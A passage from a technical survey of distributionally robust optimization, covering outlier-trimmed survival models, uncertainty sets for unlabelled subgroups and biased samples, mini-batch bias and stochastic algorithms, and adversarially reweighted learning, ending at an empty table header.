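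Their method keeps two sets of weights. One set minimizes the loss, with each of the n patients limited to a weight of 1/((1 − ε)n), which reduces the influence of likely outliers. The other maximizes the loss, with each patient limited to 1/α times their weight in the first set. The algorithm updates both sets by gradient steps before it updates the model. If the loss is an ordinary sum over examples, the method has the same objective as CVaR with DORO.

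In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 90% of the training data came from one group, 8% came from another and 2% were outliers. They measured how often a model correctly ranks pairs of patients by survival time, where 0.5 is chance. On the worse of the two groups, the standard Cox model scored about 0.55. The new method's score fluctuated widely without trimming, but reached nearly 0.70 with trimming at ε = 0.05.

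They also used two medical datasets, METABRIC, which covers breast cancer patients, and FLC, which comes from a study of blood proteins and survival in the general population. They gave the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk artificial survival times that contradicted the prediction. With linear models, the ranking scores on the worst of four groups were:

| Method | METABRIC | FLC |
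|---|---|---|
| Regularized Cox model | 0.501 | 0.618 |
| Cox model robust to outliers | 0.562 | 0.611 |
| Chi-square set | 0.574 | 0.626 |
| Trimming and reweighting | 0.613 | 0.631 |

Kim and colleagues chose the settings by the average loss on the worst 10% of the validation data, so unlike the DORO experiments, these used no group labels for model selection. The gain on METABRIC is substantial, but on FLC the lead over the chi-square set is only 0.005, and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.036. The predicted survival probabilities also became less accurate. On FLC, their average squared error was 0.119, compared with 0.100 for the regularized Cox model, so a doctor who needs a probability and not just a ranking might prefer the Cox model.

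## 2018 onward: sets limited to subpopulations and covariate shifts

Hu and colleagues let the adversary change only the proportions of categories that the modeller has labelled, but often nobody has recorded the groups that matter. The developers of a speech recognizer, for example, may suspect that it works badly for some accents without knowing which users have them. From 2018, researchers looked for uncertainty sets that cover shifts in the proportions of such unlabelled groups and leave out most other reweightings.

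### Groups without labels

CVaR at level α caps every density ratio at 1/α, so it bounds from above the average loss of any group that makes up at least a share α of the data. The modeller can train without group labels but needs a lower bound on the smallest group's share.

A chi-square set gives the same protection if it is large enough. For a group with α = 0.1 that does not overlap with the rest of the data, the density ratio is 10 inside the group and 0 outside, so the divergence is 0.1 × 40.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5. No group of this size has a larger divergence. Zhai and colleagues use a larger radius in their work on DORO, (1/α − 1)²/2, which is 40.5. That radius would be necessary only if every example had a density ratio of 10, but at most a tenth of them can.

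The extra distributions in a chi-square ball can raise the worst-case error far above the error on any group with a tenth of the data. If a classifier has an overall error rate of 1%, its error rate on such a group is at most 10%, which happens when all its errors fall on that group. This is also the CVaR. The worst-case error is 31% for a chi-square radius ρ of 4.5 and 91% for a radius of 40.5. Between these radii, the factor √(1 + 2ρ) in the dual form that Duchi and Namkoong use rises from 3.2 to 9.1. The larger set lets the adversary put all the weight on any 1.2% of the data, and at that extreme 10,000 examples carry about as much information as 122 equally weighted ones.

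CVaR can also be a loose bound. If a model makes errors on 1% of examples and they are spread evenly over all groups, every group has an error rate of 1%, but the CVaR is still 10%.

### Users who leave

A small group can shrink further because of the model itself. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that keep retraining on their users' data. A badly served group loses users, supplies less data for the next round and then gets even worse predictions. In their model, the expected number of users in group k changes from one round to the next as

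new λₖ = λₖ · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the share of its users who stay, and bₖ is the number who join.

One of their examples has two groups of equal size, with every member of one group at −1 and every member of the other at 1. The model is a single number θ with squared error, and a share e^(−loss) of each group stays each round. At θ = 0, both groups have a loss of 1 and keep 37% of their users. This state is fair but unstable under ERM, which sets θ to the average. If one group becomes slightly larger, θ moves towards it, so its members become more likely to stay and the others more likely to leave. A small gap in size grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, each round. With absolute error, θ is the median, so it jumps to the larger group as soon as the sizes differ.

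Hashimoto and colleagues train against a chi-square set in each round, with the same oversized radius as in the DORO paper. They prove that a group stays above a minimum share of users if its loss stays low enough. For example, suppose the group supplies 20% of new users, no group ever keeps more than 90% of its users, and the total number of users is not too large at the start. The group then stays above 10% of all users as long as it keeps at least 80% of its own each round. The worst-case loss is at least as high as the group's loss, so it is enough to bring it below the level at which 80% stay.

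Training may be unable to reach that level, and the oversized radius makes it harder to certify a well-served group. A service also rarely knows how retention depends on loss, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify.

In a simulation, two groups each gained 1,000 new users per round, and the share of users who stayed equaled the model's accuracy on their group. ERM began with similar accuracy on both groups, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

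They also tested text autocompletion with 1,000 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker retyped ten tweets, in either African-American English or Standard American English, with help from a model trained on one of five mixtures of the two. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. Hashimoto and colleagues fed these answers into the equation above. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the majority. The workers were copying other people's tweets, and the departures over time were simulated, so the experiment supports the claim about model quality better than the claim about the loop.

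### Reweighting inputs but not labels

An adversary that reweights whole examples can exploit noise in the labels. Suppose 80% of inputs are ambiguous, and a model's loss on them is 2 in a quarter of cases and 0 in the rest, depending on the random label. On the other 20% of inputs, the loss is always 1. With α = 0.2, the CVaR is 2, because the worst fifth of the examples are exactly the ambiguous ones whose labels give a loss of 2. Changing only the mix of inputs could never produce that population.

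Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, therefore let the adversary reweight inputs, again by a factor of at most 1/α, while the distribution of labels at each input stays the same. Write m(x) for the average loss at input x over all the labels that x might have. The worst-case loss is the CVaR of this conditional average:

min over η of η + (1/α) · E_P[max(0, m(X) − η)]

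In the example, m is 0.5 for ambiguous inputs and 1 for the others, so the worst-case loss is 1 instead of 2. This worst-case loss never exceeds the ordinary CVaR, and the two are equal when the input determines the label.

The difficulty is that m(x) is unknown. If several people label each input, the modeller can average their labels. With n inputs and k labels for each, the error in estimating the worst-case loss shrinks like 1/√n or 1/√k, whichever is larger. A patient record, however, usually comes with one outcome. The expectation in the formula also equals

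max over h of E_P[h(X) · (ℓ − η)]

where h gives each input a weight between 0 and 1. But if every input in the sample is unique, h can single out each example by its input and respond to its particular label, which brings back the ordinary CVaR.

Duchi and colleagues prevent this by assuming that m changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. They also replace the objective with an upper bound, which in their main version is

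min over η ≥ 0 of η + (1/α) · √(E_P[max(0, m(X) − η)²])

The adversary's weight now rises in proportion to m(x) − η instead of jumping at the threshold, so it is smooth whenever m is, and the search can be limited to smooth weights. The drawback is that for α = 0.1 this bound corresponds to a chi-square set over inputs with a radius of 49.5, even larger than 40.5. But the adversary can no longer gain much by exploiting label noise.

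In the dual form, limiting the adversary to smooth weights amounts to letting some of each example's loss move to other examples, with a penalty that grows with distance. This can separate a mislabelled chest X-ray from one taken at a rarely seen hospital. With f-divergence sets, the two must get equal weight if their losses are equal. If the mislabelled image resembles many images with low losses, most of its loss moves to them, whereas the hospital's losses stay high if its images resemble one another and all have high losses. The distinction depends on a distance that reflects real similarity and on a suitable L. At L = 0, losses spread freely and the method reduces to ERM, while a very large L restores the adversary that reweights whole examples.

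The guaranteed rate of convergence is slow. With d features and n training examples, the gap between the trained model's worst-case loss and the best achievable bound shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)), so halving it with 10 features takes 2,048 times as much data. An upper bound on a fixed model's worst-case loss converges faster, with an error of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension. In simulations with up to 50 features, the method did better than the guaranteed rate suggests. With more than 1,000 examples, it beat both ERM and the whole-example adversary on the worst 5% of inputs.

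Three experiments used real data:

- In a word-similarity task, 13 people rated each pair of words from 0 to 10. On the worst 5% or so of pairs, ERM's predictions were close to random. Reweighting whole examples cut the error by nearly half, and reweighting only inputs cut it further.
- Models that learned to predict quality ratings from 1,500 red wines then had to rate white wines. The new method had a lower loss than both alternatives, on average and on the worst subsets of white wines.
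- On the COMPAS data about reoffending, Duchi and colleagues split people by seven attributes and measured the error rate on the worse side of each split. It was about 38% for ERM on six of the splits and 45% on the seventh, which separates young people from the rest. CVaR over whole examples raised these errors by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points. With its best setting of L, the new method lowered six of them by 1.1 to 2.6 points and left the seventh almost unchanged.

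The word-similarity result is the clearest test of the idea because averaging 13 ratings removes most of the label noise from the evaluation. On COMPAS, the best L was very small, which makes the method close to ERM. Much of its advantage there therefore comes from avoiding the damage CVaR does.

### Mixtures of topics

A language model predicts the text itself, so there is no separate label whose noise the method could average out. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on a mixture of Yelp reviews and news, then tested them on reviews alone. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. A model trained only on reviews reached 32. When 90% of the training sentences came from news, perplexity rose to 43, although the number of reviews was the same. Using CVaR over individual sentences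 raised it further, to above 80 at α = 0.2, because CVaR focuses on the hardest sentences, which are garbled fragments that no realistic test set consists of.

Their method, topic CVaR, lets the adversary raise the share of any topic by a factor of at most 1/α but keeps the distribution of sentences within each topic fixed. An algorithm clusters the sentences into ten topics by their words, so nobody has to label the text.

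The loss also needs a correction, for the same reason that Agarwal and Zhang later turned to regret. News is harder to predict than reviews, so an adversary that maximizes the raw loss picks news even when the model can barely improve there. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss, which they get from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. An error in the estimate does no harm if it is the same for every topic.

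During training, the algorithm keeps a running average of each topic's corrected loss. It goes through the topics from worst to best and assigns each one a probability of 1/α times its training share until the total reaches 1. If α = 0.2 and the topics, from worst to best, have training shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, they get probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Sentences from the worst topic count five times as much as usual in the gradient step. To keep training stable, Oren and colleagues never set α below 0.2 and never let a topic's weight fall below a tenth of its usual value.

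When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, reversing half of the increase caused by adding news. It performed nearly as well as a version that was given the corpus each sentence came from. Without the correction for difficulty, the model concentrated almost entirely on news. With α = 0.2 and no news in the training data, the unnecessary caution raised perplexity by about 2 points. Topic CVaR also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which were not in the training data. Reviews and news are easy to tell apart by their words, though, and the method would help less if the deployment data differed from the training data in ways that did not follow the topics.

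### Labels that shift within limits

Assuming that the distribution of labels at each input stays fixed is too optimistic when people with the same recorded characteristics differ in unrecorded ways. Duchi and colleagues extend their method by letting an unrecorded factor change the average loss at any input by up to δ. As δ grows, the method approaches one that reweights whole examples.

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, bound the change in the labels directly. One of their motivating cases is the Household Pulse Survey, an online survey by the US Census Bureau with a response rate of 2% to 10%. Its estimates of anxiety and depression are implausibly high, possibly because the people who answer differ psychologically from others of the same age, income and education. Sahoo and colleagues assume that a person's chance of entering the training data is within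 a factor Γ of the average chance for people with the same input x. This is equivalent to

1/Γ ≤ Q(y|x) / P(y|x) ≤ Γ for every x and y

The mix of inputs may change by any amount, as long as the deployment inputs and the training inputs cover the same range.

At each input, the adversary multiplies the weight of the worst outcomes by Γ and divides the weight of the rest by Γ. For the weights to add up to 1, the worst outcomes must make up a fraction 1/(Γ + 1), which is a third when Γ = 2. The resulting training loss is

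ℓ/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) · a(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ) · max(0, ℓ − a(x))

One neural network makes the predictions and a second learns the threshold a(x). (Exact dual forms are harder to prove when a set imposes a constraint at every value of a continuous input. Chen and Roth (2026), in *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport*, give sufficient conditions for a broad class of such sets.)

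A flexible model can fit each input separately, so its best predictions do not depend on how common each input will be in deployment. A linear model has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, so the modeller also needs to know the mix of inputs in deployment.

Replacing a(x) with a single number gives a set that limits the density ratio of whole examples to between 1/Γ and Γ. Sahoo and colleagues compare the two sets in an example with one binary input. The outcome is 4 or −4 when x = 0 and 10 or −10 when x = 1, and the positive outcome has probability 2/3 in both cases. Three quarters of the data have x = 1. Their formulas for squared error give these predictions:

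| Method | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Whole examples, Γ = 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.19 |
| Whole examples, Γ = 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Labels given inputs, Γ = 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Labels given inputs, Γ = 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

If positive outcomes may be overrepresented, both predictions should move towards zero. The whole-example adversary puts more weight on x = 1, where errors are larger, and reduces the weight of both outcomes at x = 0 by the same factor. The prediction at x = 0 is therefore not protected against the overrepresentation, and at Γ = 1.5 it is higher than the prediction at x = 1. Making x = 1 more common increases the average loss, but training against this shift does not help a model that already uses x as an input and can adjust its predictions to it.

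In one experiment, Sahoo and colleagues predicted how long patients stay in intensive care, after resampling the training data to favour certain lengths of stay. As Γ increased, their method did worse on data with the same bias and better on the original patients. The whole-example method offered no better trade-off than ERM. In another experiment, they trained models on the online survey and tested them on a telephone survey with a 44% response rate. Their method had a lower loss on the telephone survey than the whole-example method at every Γ they tried, for both linear models and neural networks. The telephone survey had not measured the same mental-health score, so they estimated it from a related question.

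When Γ became too large, the loss on the telephone survey rose again. Researchers cannot find that threshold from the online responses alone, because those responses contain no information about people who did not answer.

### What each set holds fixed

| Set | What the adversary may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR over examples | The weight of any example, up to 1/α times | Nothing beyond the cap |
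| Covariate mixtures | The weight of any input, up to 1/α times | The distribution of labels at each input |
| Topic CVaR | The share of any topic, up to 1/α times | The distribution of sentences within each topic |
| Biased sampling | The mix of inputs freely, and the probability of each label at an input by a factor of up to Γ | Nothing beyond the limit on labels |

In the Californian income data, no density ratio exceeds 4 in the shift from young to old. If only age changes, a covariate-mixture set with α = 0.25 and a biased-sampling set with Γ = 1 both contain this shift. In the move to Puerto Rico, the relation between income and the recorded characteristics changes, so a covariate-mixture set cannot contain the new distribution for any α. If 30% of people with a certain profile earn more than $50,000 in California and 15% do in Puerto Rico, the biased-sampling set needs a Γ of at least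 2 to contain it.

All four sets exclude inputs and topics absent from the training data, so the improvements on white wine and hotel reviews are encouraging but fall outside the sets' guarantees.

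## 2020 onward: stochastic algorithms for large datasets and models

Ordinary training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is noisy, but its average over all possible batches equals the gradient on the full data, so the errors tend to cancel over many steps. With a reweighting adversary they don't cancel, because an example's weight depends on how its loss compares with all the others, and a batch contains only a few of them. (The penalty method for Wasserstein sets avoids this problem, since each example has its own perturbation problem.)

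### The bias of a small batch

For the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2, CVaR with α = 0.5 is 0.64. In a batch of two examples, the worst half is simply the larger loss. If the two draws are independent, so that the same example can come up twice, there are 25 equally likely ordered pairs. The larger loss is 1.2 in nine of them, 0.3 in seven, 0.2 in eight and 0.1 in one, so the average batch value is

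(9 × 1.2 + 7 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1)/25 = 0.584

The ten pairs of distinct examples have an average of 0.63, which is also too low.

The gradient has the same bias. On the full data, the adversary gives the five examples weights of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Averaged over the 25 pairs, the weights are 0.04, 0.16, 0.16, 0.28 and 0.36. Even when both examples in a pair are easy, the adversary puts all the weight on the worst half of the pair, so one of them gets weight that it would not get on the full data. In a batch of one, the only example gets all the weight, so training reduces to ERM, with an average of 0.40. Batches of four raise the average to 0.615.

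The dual form explains why the batch value is, on average, never higher than the full-data value. The full-data problem uses a single threshold η for all examples, and choosing the best η separately for each batch can lower the average minimum but not raise it.

### Three earlier approaches

The simplest remedy is to use all n examples at every step. Finding the weights takes only a sort for CVaR or a one-dimensional search for a chi-square set. Most of the computation goes into evaluating every example's loss and gradient. For convex losses, getting within ε of the lowest worst-case loss takes about 1/ε² steps and therefore n/ε² evaluations, compared with 1/ε² for ERM.

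Another approach applies stochastic gradient descent to the dual form, which is an ordinary average over examples when η is treated as a separate variable. Batch gradients are then unbiased but very noisy. For CVaR with α = 0.01, about 99 of every 100 examples contribute nothing, and the gradient of the remaining one is multiplied by 100. The noise is worse for divergence balls because their dual form divides by λ. Under a chi-square set, the gradient of an example whose loss is 1 above η is multiplied by 101 at λ = 0.01 and by 1,001 at λ = 0.001. Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, report that this approach failed in extensive simulations, even when they kept λ above a slowly shrinking floor. The experiments in *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization*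 (2018) suggest that λ is likely to approach zero in practice.

Namkoong and Duchi instead let the model and the adversary take turns. Their primal-dual algorithm stores a weight for every training example and repeats two steps:

- Draw an example with probability equal to its weight, and update the model with that example's ordinary gradient.
- Divide the example's loss by its weight, add a multiple of the result to the weight, and project all the weights back onto the uncertainty set.

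Dividing each loss by the example's weight corrects for how rarely the algorithm draws some examples. An example with weight 0.01 comes up once in 100 draws on average, so its loss counts 100 times when it does. For chi-square sets, Namkoong and Duchi impose a minimum weight to keep this factor bounded, and store the weights in a search tree so that each update takes time proportional to log n for n examples.

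With a radius of ρ/n, the algorithm needs about 1/ε² steps regardless of dataset size. *Stochastic First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) strengthened this result from convergence on average to convergence with high probability. But if the radius stays fixed at ρ, to protect against real changes in the distribution, the bound on the number of steps grows to (1 + ρn)/ε², according to *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* by Levy, Carmon, Duchi and Sidford. For a radius of 1 or more, this is no better than using the full data.

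### How large a batch must be

Levy and colleagues accepted the bias and measured how quickly it shrinks. If the losses lie between 0 and B and a batch has m examples, the average batch value falls short of the full-data value by at most an amount of order

- B/√(αm) for CVaR;
- B√((1 + ρ) log m / m) for a chi-square set of radius ρ;
- B²/(λm) for a chi-square penalty with multiplier λ.

Losses that take only two values come close to these limits. If the losses are spread out without large gaps, the bias shrinks like 1/m for all three objectives. Ignoring constants, limiting the bias to 1% of B takes 100,000 examples per batch for CVaR with α = 0.1, but only 100 for a penalty with λ = B.

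For CVaR and the penalty, the variance of the gradient also falls as 1/m, where m is the batch size. A batch ten times as large therefore permits longer steps, so the total work stays about the same, up to a point. But with the chi-square set, the variance stays at order ρ for some losses, no matter how large the batch is.

### The multilevel Monte Carlo gradient

Large batches remove the bias but make every step expensive. Levy and colleagues adapted a technique by Blanchet and Glynn that has the bias of a large batch at close to the cost of a small one:

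1. Choose a smallest batch size m₀ and a largest one, m = m₀ · 2^K.
2. Draw a level J between 1 and K, with probability 1/2 for level 1, 1/4 for level 2 and so on. The last level gets whatever probability is left.
3. Draw m₀ · 2^J examples. Compute the robust gradient on all of them, and subtract the average of the robust gradients on the two halves.
4. Divide this difference by the probability of level J, and add the robust gradient on the first m₀ examples.

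The difference in step 3 estimates how much the gradient changes when the batch size doubles. Dividing by the probability corrects for how rarely each level occurs, so on average the changes add up to the gradient for a batch of size m. With m₀ = 10 and K = 10, a step uses 110 examples on average, while a direct computation would use 10,240.

The same procedure can estimate the CVaR itself. For the five losses with m₀ = 1 and K = 2, the starting value averages 0.400, and the two doublings of the batch size add 0.184 and 0.031. The total is 0.615, the average for batches of four. But single estimates vary a great deal. Suppose level 1 is drawn and the sampled losses are 1.2 and then 0.2. The batch value is 1.2 and the halves average 0.7. Doubling the difference of 0.5 and adding the first loss gives 2.2, well above the largest loss in the data.

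Levy and colleagues prove that, for CVaR and the chi-square penalty, the mean squared length of the gradient estimate grows only with the logarithm of m. Stochastic gradient descent then needs about 1/(αε²) evaluations for CVaR and 1/(λε²) for the penalty, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the size of the dataset or the number of parameters. This bound fails for the chi-square set, so they optimize the penalized objective over the model and λ together. They split the range of λ into intervals whose ends differ by a factor of two, which brings the total to about ρ/ε³ evaluations.

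### Lower bounds and the ball method

The rates for CVaR and the penalty are essentially the best possible for an algorithm that learns about the data only by evaluating randomly drawn examples. In the proof for the penalty, only a fraction of examples proportional to λ is informative about the best model, and the algorithm needs to draw about 1/ε² of them. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, CVaR takes on the order of a million evaluations and ERM about 10,000. For the chi-square set, the known lower bound was ρ/ε², and Levy and colleagues left open the gap between it and the upper bound.

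These limits do not apply to an algorithm that can occasionally go through the whole dataset. Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, repeatedly minimize the objective inside a small ball around the current parameters. Losses barely change within the ball, so example weights computed once at its centre need only modest corrections. For any f-divergence set, the method uses about 1/ε^(2/3) balls and n/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² evaluations in total.

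Which algorithm needs fewer evaluations depends on the accuracy required. For a million examples and a chi-square radius of 1, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the multilevel method needs about 1 million evaluations to reach ε = 0.01, and the ball method needs 22 million. To reach ε = 0.001, the multilevel method needs 1 billion and the ball method 100 million, while the full-data method would need a trillion.

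### Digits and ImageNet

Levy and colleagues tested plain batches and the multilevel gradient on two tasks. One was the mixture of 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits from Duchi and Namkoong's earlier experiment. The other was ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In both, they trained a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network, which keeps the problem convex. The table shows how many passes over the data it took to get within 2% of the lowest robust loss:

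| Data | Objective | Best batch size | Full data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | CVaR, α = 0.02 | 115 | 1,035 | 9 |
| Digits | Chi-square set, ρ = 1 | 60 | 570 | 9.5 |
| Digits | Chi-square penalty, λ = 0.05 | 104 | 1,680 | 16 |
| ImageNet | CVaR, α = 0.1 | 9 | 245 | 27 |
| ImageNet | Chi-square set, ρ = 1 | 5 | 160 | 32 |
| ImageNet | Chi-square penalty, λ = 0.4 | 5 | 180 | 36 |

The best results all came from plain mini-batch gradient estimates, which are biased, with batches of 50 to 5,000 examples. On the ImageNet penalty objective, batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes, compared with 380 minutes for the full-data method. The multilevel gradient estimator has an optimal rate, but it was too noisy to get within 2% of the optimum on the penalty objective for either dataset in the time allowed.

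Levy and colleagues measured the bias of small batches directly and found it about as large as the theory predicts, so a small bias does not explain why small batches worked. They suggest that the bias is nearly the same for every model, which would lower the whole objective but leave the best model almost unchanged. They did not test this explanation.

Stochastic gradients on the dual form matched plain batches for small uncertainty sets but performed worse for larger ones. The primal-dual method was faster than plain batches on the digits but much slower on ImageNet. Its noise depends on the sum of the squared losses, and the classifier misclassified fewer than 100 training digits, compared with more than 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

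The robust classifiers also did somewhat better where ERM was weakest. On the digits, the loss on the worst subgroup fell by 17.5% to 27%, with little change in accuracy. On the ten worst ImageNet classes, the loss fell by 5% to 10% and accuracy rose by about four percentage points, while average accuracy dropped by about one point. The researchers used subgroup labels in the validation data to help choose the size of the uncertainty set.

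### Non-convex losses

The bounds on batch bias hold for any model, but the convergence rates above require convex losses. For neural networks, researchers settle for a stationary point, where the gradient of the robust objective has length at most ε.

Distributionally robust training is harder to optimize than ordinary training. *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the loss grows like x² and has bounded noise. Under a chi-square penalty, the objective grows like x⁴/4, so at x = 10 its curvature is about 300 instead of 2, and the gradient noise also increases with x. A step length that works in one region is therefore far too long in another.

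However, the curvature and the noise are large only where the gradient is large. Jin and colleagues therefore average recent gradients and take a step of fixed length in that direction. This method reaches a stationary point in about 1/ε⁴ evaluations, the same rate as for ordinary smooth non-convex problems. In a test that predicted age from photographs of faces, it converged in 25 passes over the data, while plain stochastic gradient descent had not converged after 100. On a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, it reached 49.8% accuracy on the worst class, compared with 44.8% for gradient descent with momentum on the same robust objective.

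This theory does not cover CVaR because CVaR's dual form has a kink at the threshold. Jin and colleagues replaced max(0, s)/α with the smooth function (1/α) · log(1 − α + αe^s). This removed the spikes from their training curves and gave a lower CVaR. *Lower- and upper-C² integrands* (2026), a study of function classes for stochastic non-convex optimization, includes CVaR among its examples and minimizes over the model and the threshold together.

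### Estimating the normalizer

The KL adversary reweights examples by exponential tilting, which gives each example a weight of e^(ℓ/λ) divided by the average of e^(ℓ/λ) over the data. Estimating this average, the normalizer, from a batch causes the batch bias. With a batch of one, the estimate is the example's own exponential, so every example gets a weight of 1 regardless of its loss.

The remedy is to carry an estimate u of the normalizer from batch to batch. In its simplest form, this is a moving average:

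u ← (1 − β)u + β · (average of e^(ℓ/λ) over the current batch)

where β is a small number. For the five losses at λ = 0.5, the normalizer is 3.41. Once u is close to that value, the example with loss 1.2 gets a ratio of about 3.2 even if it is alone in its batch, and the example with loss 0.1 gets 0.36.

A moving average lags behind the model because it includes losses computed at earlier parameters. More refined methods evaluate each batch at both the old and the new parameters and use the difference to correct the estimate. *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) applied this idea to a KL penalty with fixed λ. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size*, extended it to a KL set of fixed radius, where the algorithm also has to learn λ. Their method needs about 1/ε³ evaluations with a constant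 batch size, and a simpler version without the second evaluation needs 1/ε⁴.

Qi and colleagues assume bounded losses and keep λ above a minimum, but the constants can still be enormous. With losses of up to 5 and λ = 0.1, exp(loss/λ) can reach e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

### Spectral risks and variance reduction

Spectral risks generalize CVaR by sorting the losses and applying fixed weights that never decrease as the loss grows. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 on the five losses give 0.80, halfway between the mean of 0.40 and the maximum of 1.20. Every spectral risk is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, so the bounds on batch bias for CVaR also apply to spectral risks.

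If the losses are convex and smooth and the objective includes a squared penalty on the parameters, variance-reduced methods can be much faster than plain stochastic gradient methods. They occasionally compute a full gradient, and in between use random examples only to estimate how the gradient has changed. These changes shrink as the parameters converge, which reduces the noise, so the number of steps needed to reach error ε grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². Mehta and co-authors developed two such methods, LSVRG (2023) for spectral risks and DRAGO (2024) for a broader class of penalized problems.

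In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) cite a bound for DRAGO proportional to n√n · log(1/ε) for n examples. For a method that uses the full data at every step, they prove a bound proportional to n · (L/τ) · log(1/ε), where τ is the strength of the squared penalty and L depends on how steep and how curved the losses are. With a million examples, the second bound avoids the factor of √n = 1,000 but includes L/τ, which is 10,000 if L = 10 and τ = 0.001.

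Feoktistov and colleagues explain why variance reduction is poorly suited to deep networks. It relies on each example having a fixed loss function, but data augmentation changes the example at every pass, and batch normalization makes its loss depend on the rest of the batch. Some versions also store a gradient for every example, which means storing 10¹⁴ numbers for a million examples and 100 million parameters.

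Feoktistov and colleagues developed ALSO, an algorithm for deep networks that assigns weights to groups such as classes or data sources. For each batch, it updates the model with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step length for each parameter. It then raises the weights of groups with high losses and pulls all the group weights back towards their starting values. The weights change gradually because a high loss early in training may only mean that the model has not yet learned the example. The researchers prove convergence for smooth non-convex losses and report better results than ordinary training and earlier DRO methods on several tasks, including unbalanced data and adversarial attacks.

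### Rates and their assumptions

The rates below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, except for the logarithm in the mirror-prox row. For convex losses, ε measures the distance from the best solution, and for non-convex losses it is the length of the gradient.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Assumptions about the loss | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data subgradient | Any f-divergence | Convex | n/ε² |
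| Stochastic gradient on the dual | CVaR | Convex, bounded | 1/(α²ε²) |
| Primal-dual (Namkoong and Duchi) | Chi-square, fixed radius | Convex, bounded | (1 + ρn)/ε² |
| Multilevel (Levy and colleagues) | CVaR | Convex, bounded | 1/(αε²) |
| Multilevel with ranges for λ (Levy and colleagues) | Chi-square, fixed radius | Convex, bounded | ρ/ε³ |
| Ball method (Carmon and Hausler) | Any f-divergence | Convex | n/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² |
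| Optimistic mirror-prox (Feoktistov and colleagues) | KL penalty | Convex, smooth, squared penalty on parameters | n · (L/τ) · log(1/ε) |
| Normalized momentum (Jin and colleagues) | Chi-square penalty | Non-convex, smooth | 1/ε⁴ |
| Corrected normalizer (Qi and colleagues) | KL, fixed radius | Non-convex, smooth, bounded | 1/ε³ |

All these methods also assume a limit on how fast the loss can change with the parameters.

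### Where the guarantees fail for deep networks

The convex rows of the table do not apply to deep networks, so no rate in the table guarantees that training one will bring the worst-case loss close to its minimum. The non-convex rows apply only in part, since they exclude ReLU networks. Even with smooth activations, the gradient for one layer grows with the weights of the other layers, so it is bounded only if training keeps the parameters bounded. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is also unbounded, since it grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

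Convergence to a stationary point is also a weak guarantee for a network that fits every training example. If every example's gradient has norm below ε, any weighted average of those gradients does too, so the network trained by ERM is already an ε-stationary point of the robust objective for every reweighting set.

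## 2020 onward: a second model that learns the worst distribution

When a formula sets the adversary's weights, two examples with equal losses get equal weights, even if one is a mislabelled chest X-ray and the other comes from a hospital with few examples in the training data. From 2020, researchers began replacing the formula with a second model that takes the examples themselves as input and learns which ones to emphasize.

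### Errors that a simple model can find

In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues wanted to help groups whose membership isn't recorded. Race and sex often correlate with recorded features and labels. A model's errors on a group may therefore cluster in a region that a simple function can identify, while random labelling mistakes don't cluster this way.

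Their adversary is a network f that maps an input and its label to a number between 0 and 1. Example i gets the weight

1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / [f(x₁, y₁) + … + f(xₙ, yₙ)]

and the learner and the adversary train in turn. The second term averages 1, so every example keeps at least half its usual share of the total weight. If f is 0.1 on four examples and 0.6 on a fifth, the weights are 1.5 and 4, and the fifth example's share rises from 20% to 40%.

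Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best on their small datasets, and they warn that a more expressive one could overfit to outliers. The table shows how well each method ranked positive cases above negative ones in the worst group, with a score of 0.5 equal to chance. LSAC is a dataset of law school admissions. Hashimoto and colleagues used the same chi-square method for services that lose users.

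| Method | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
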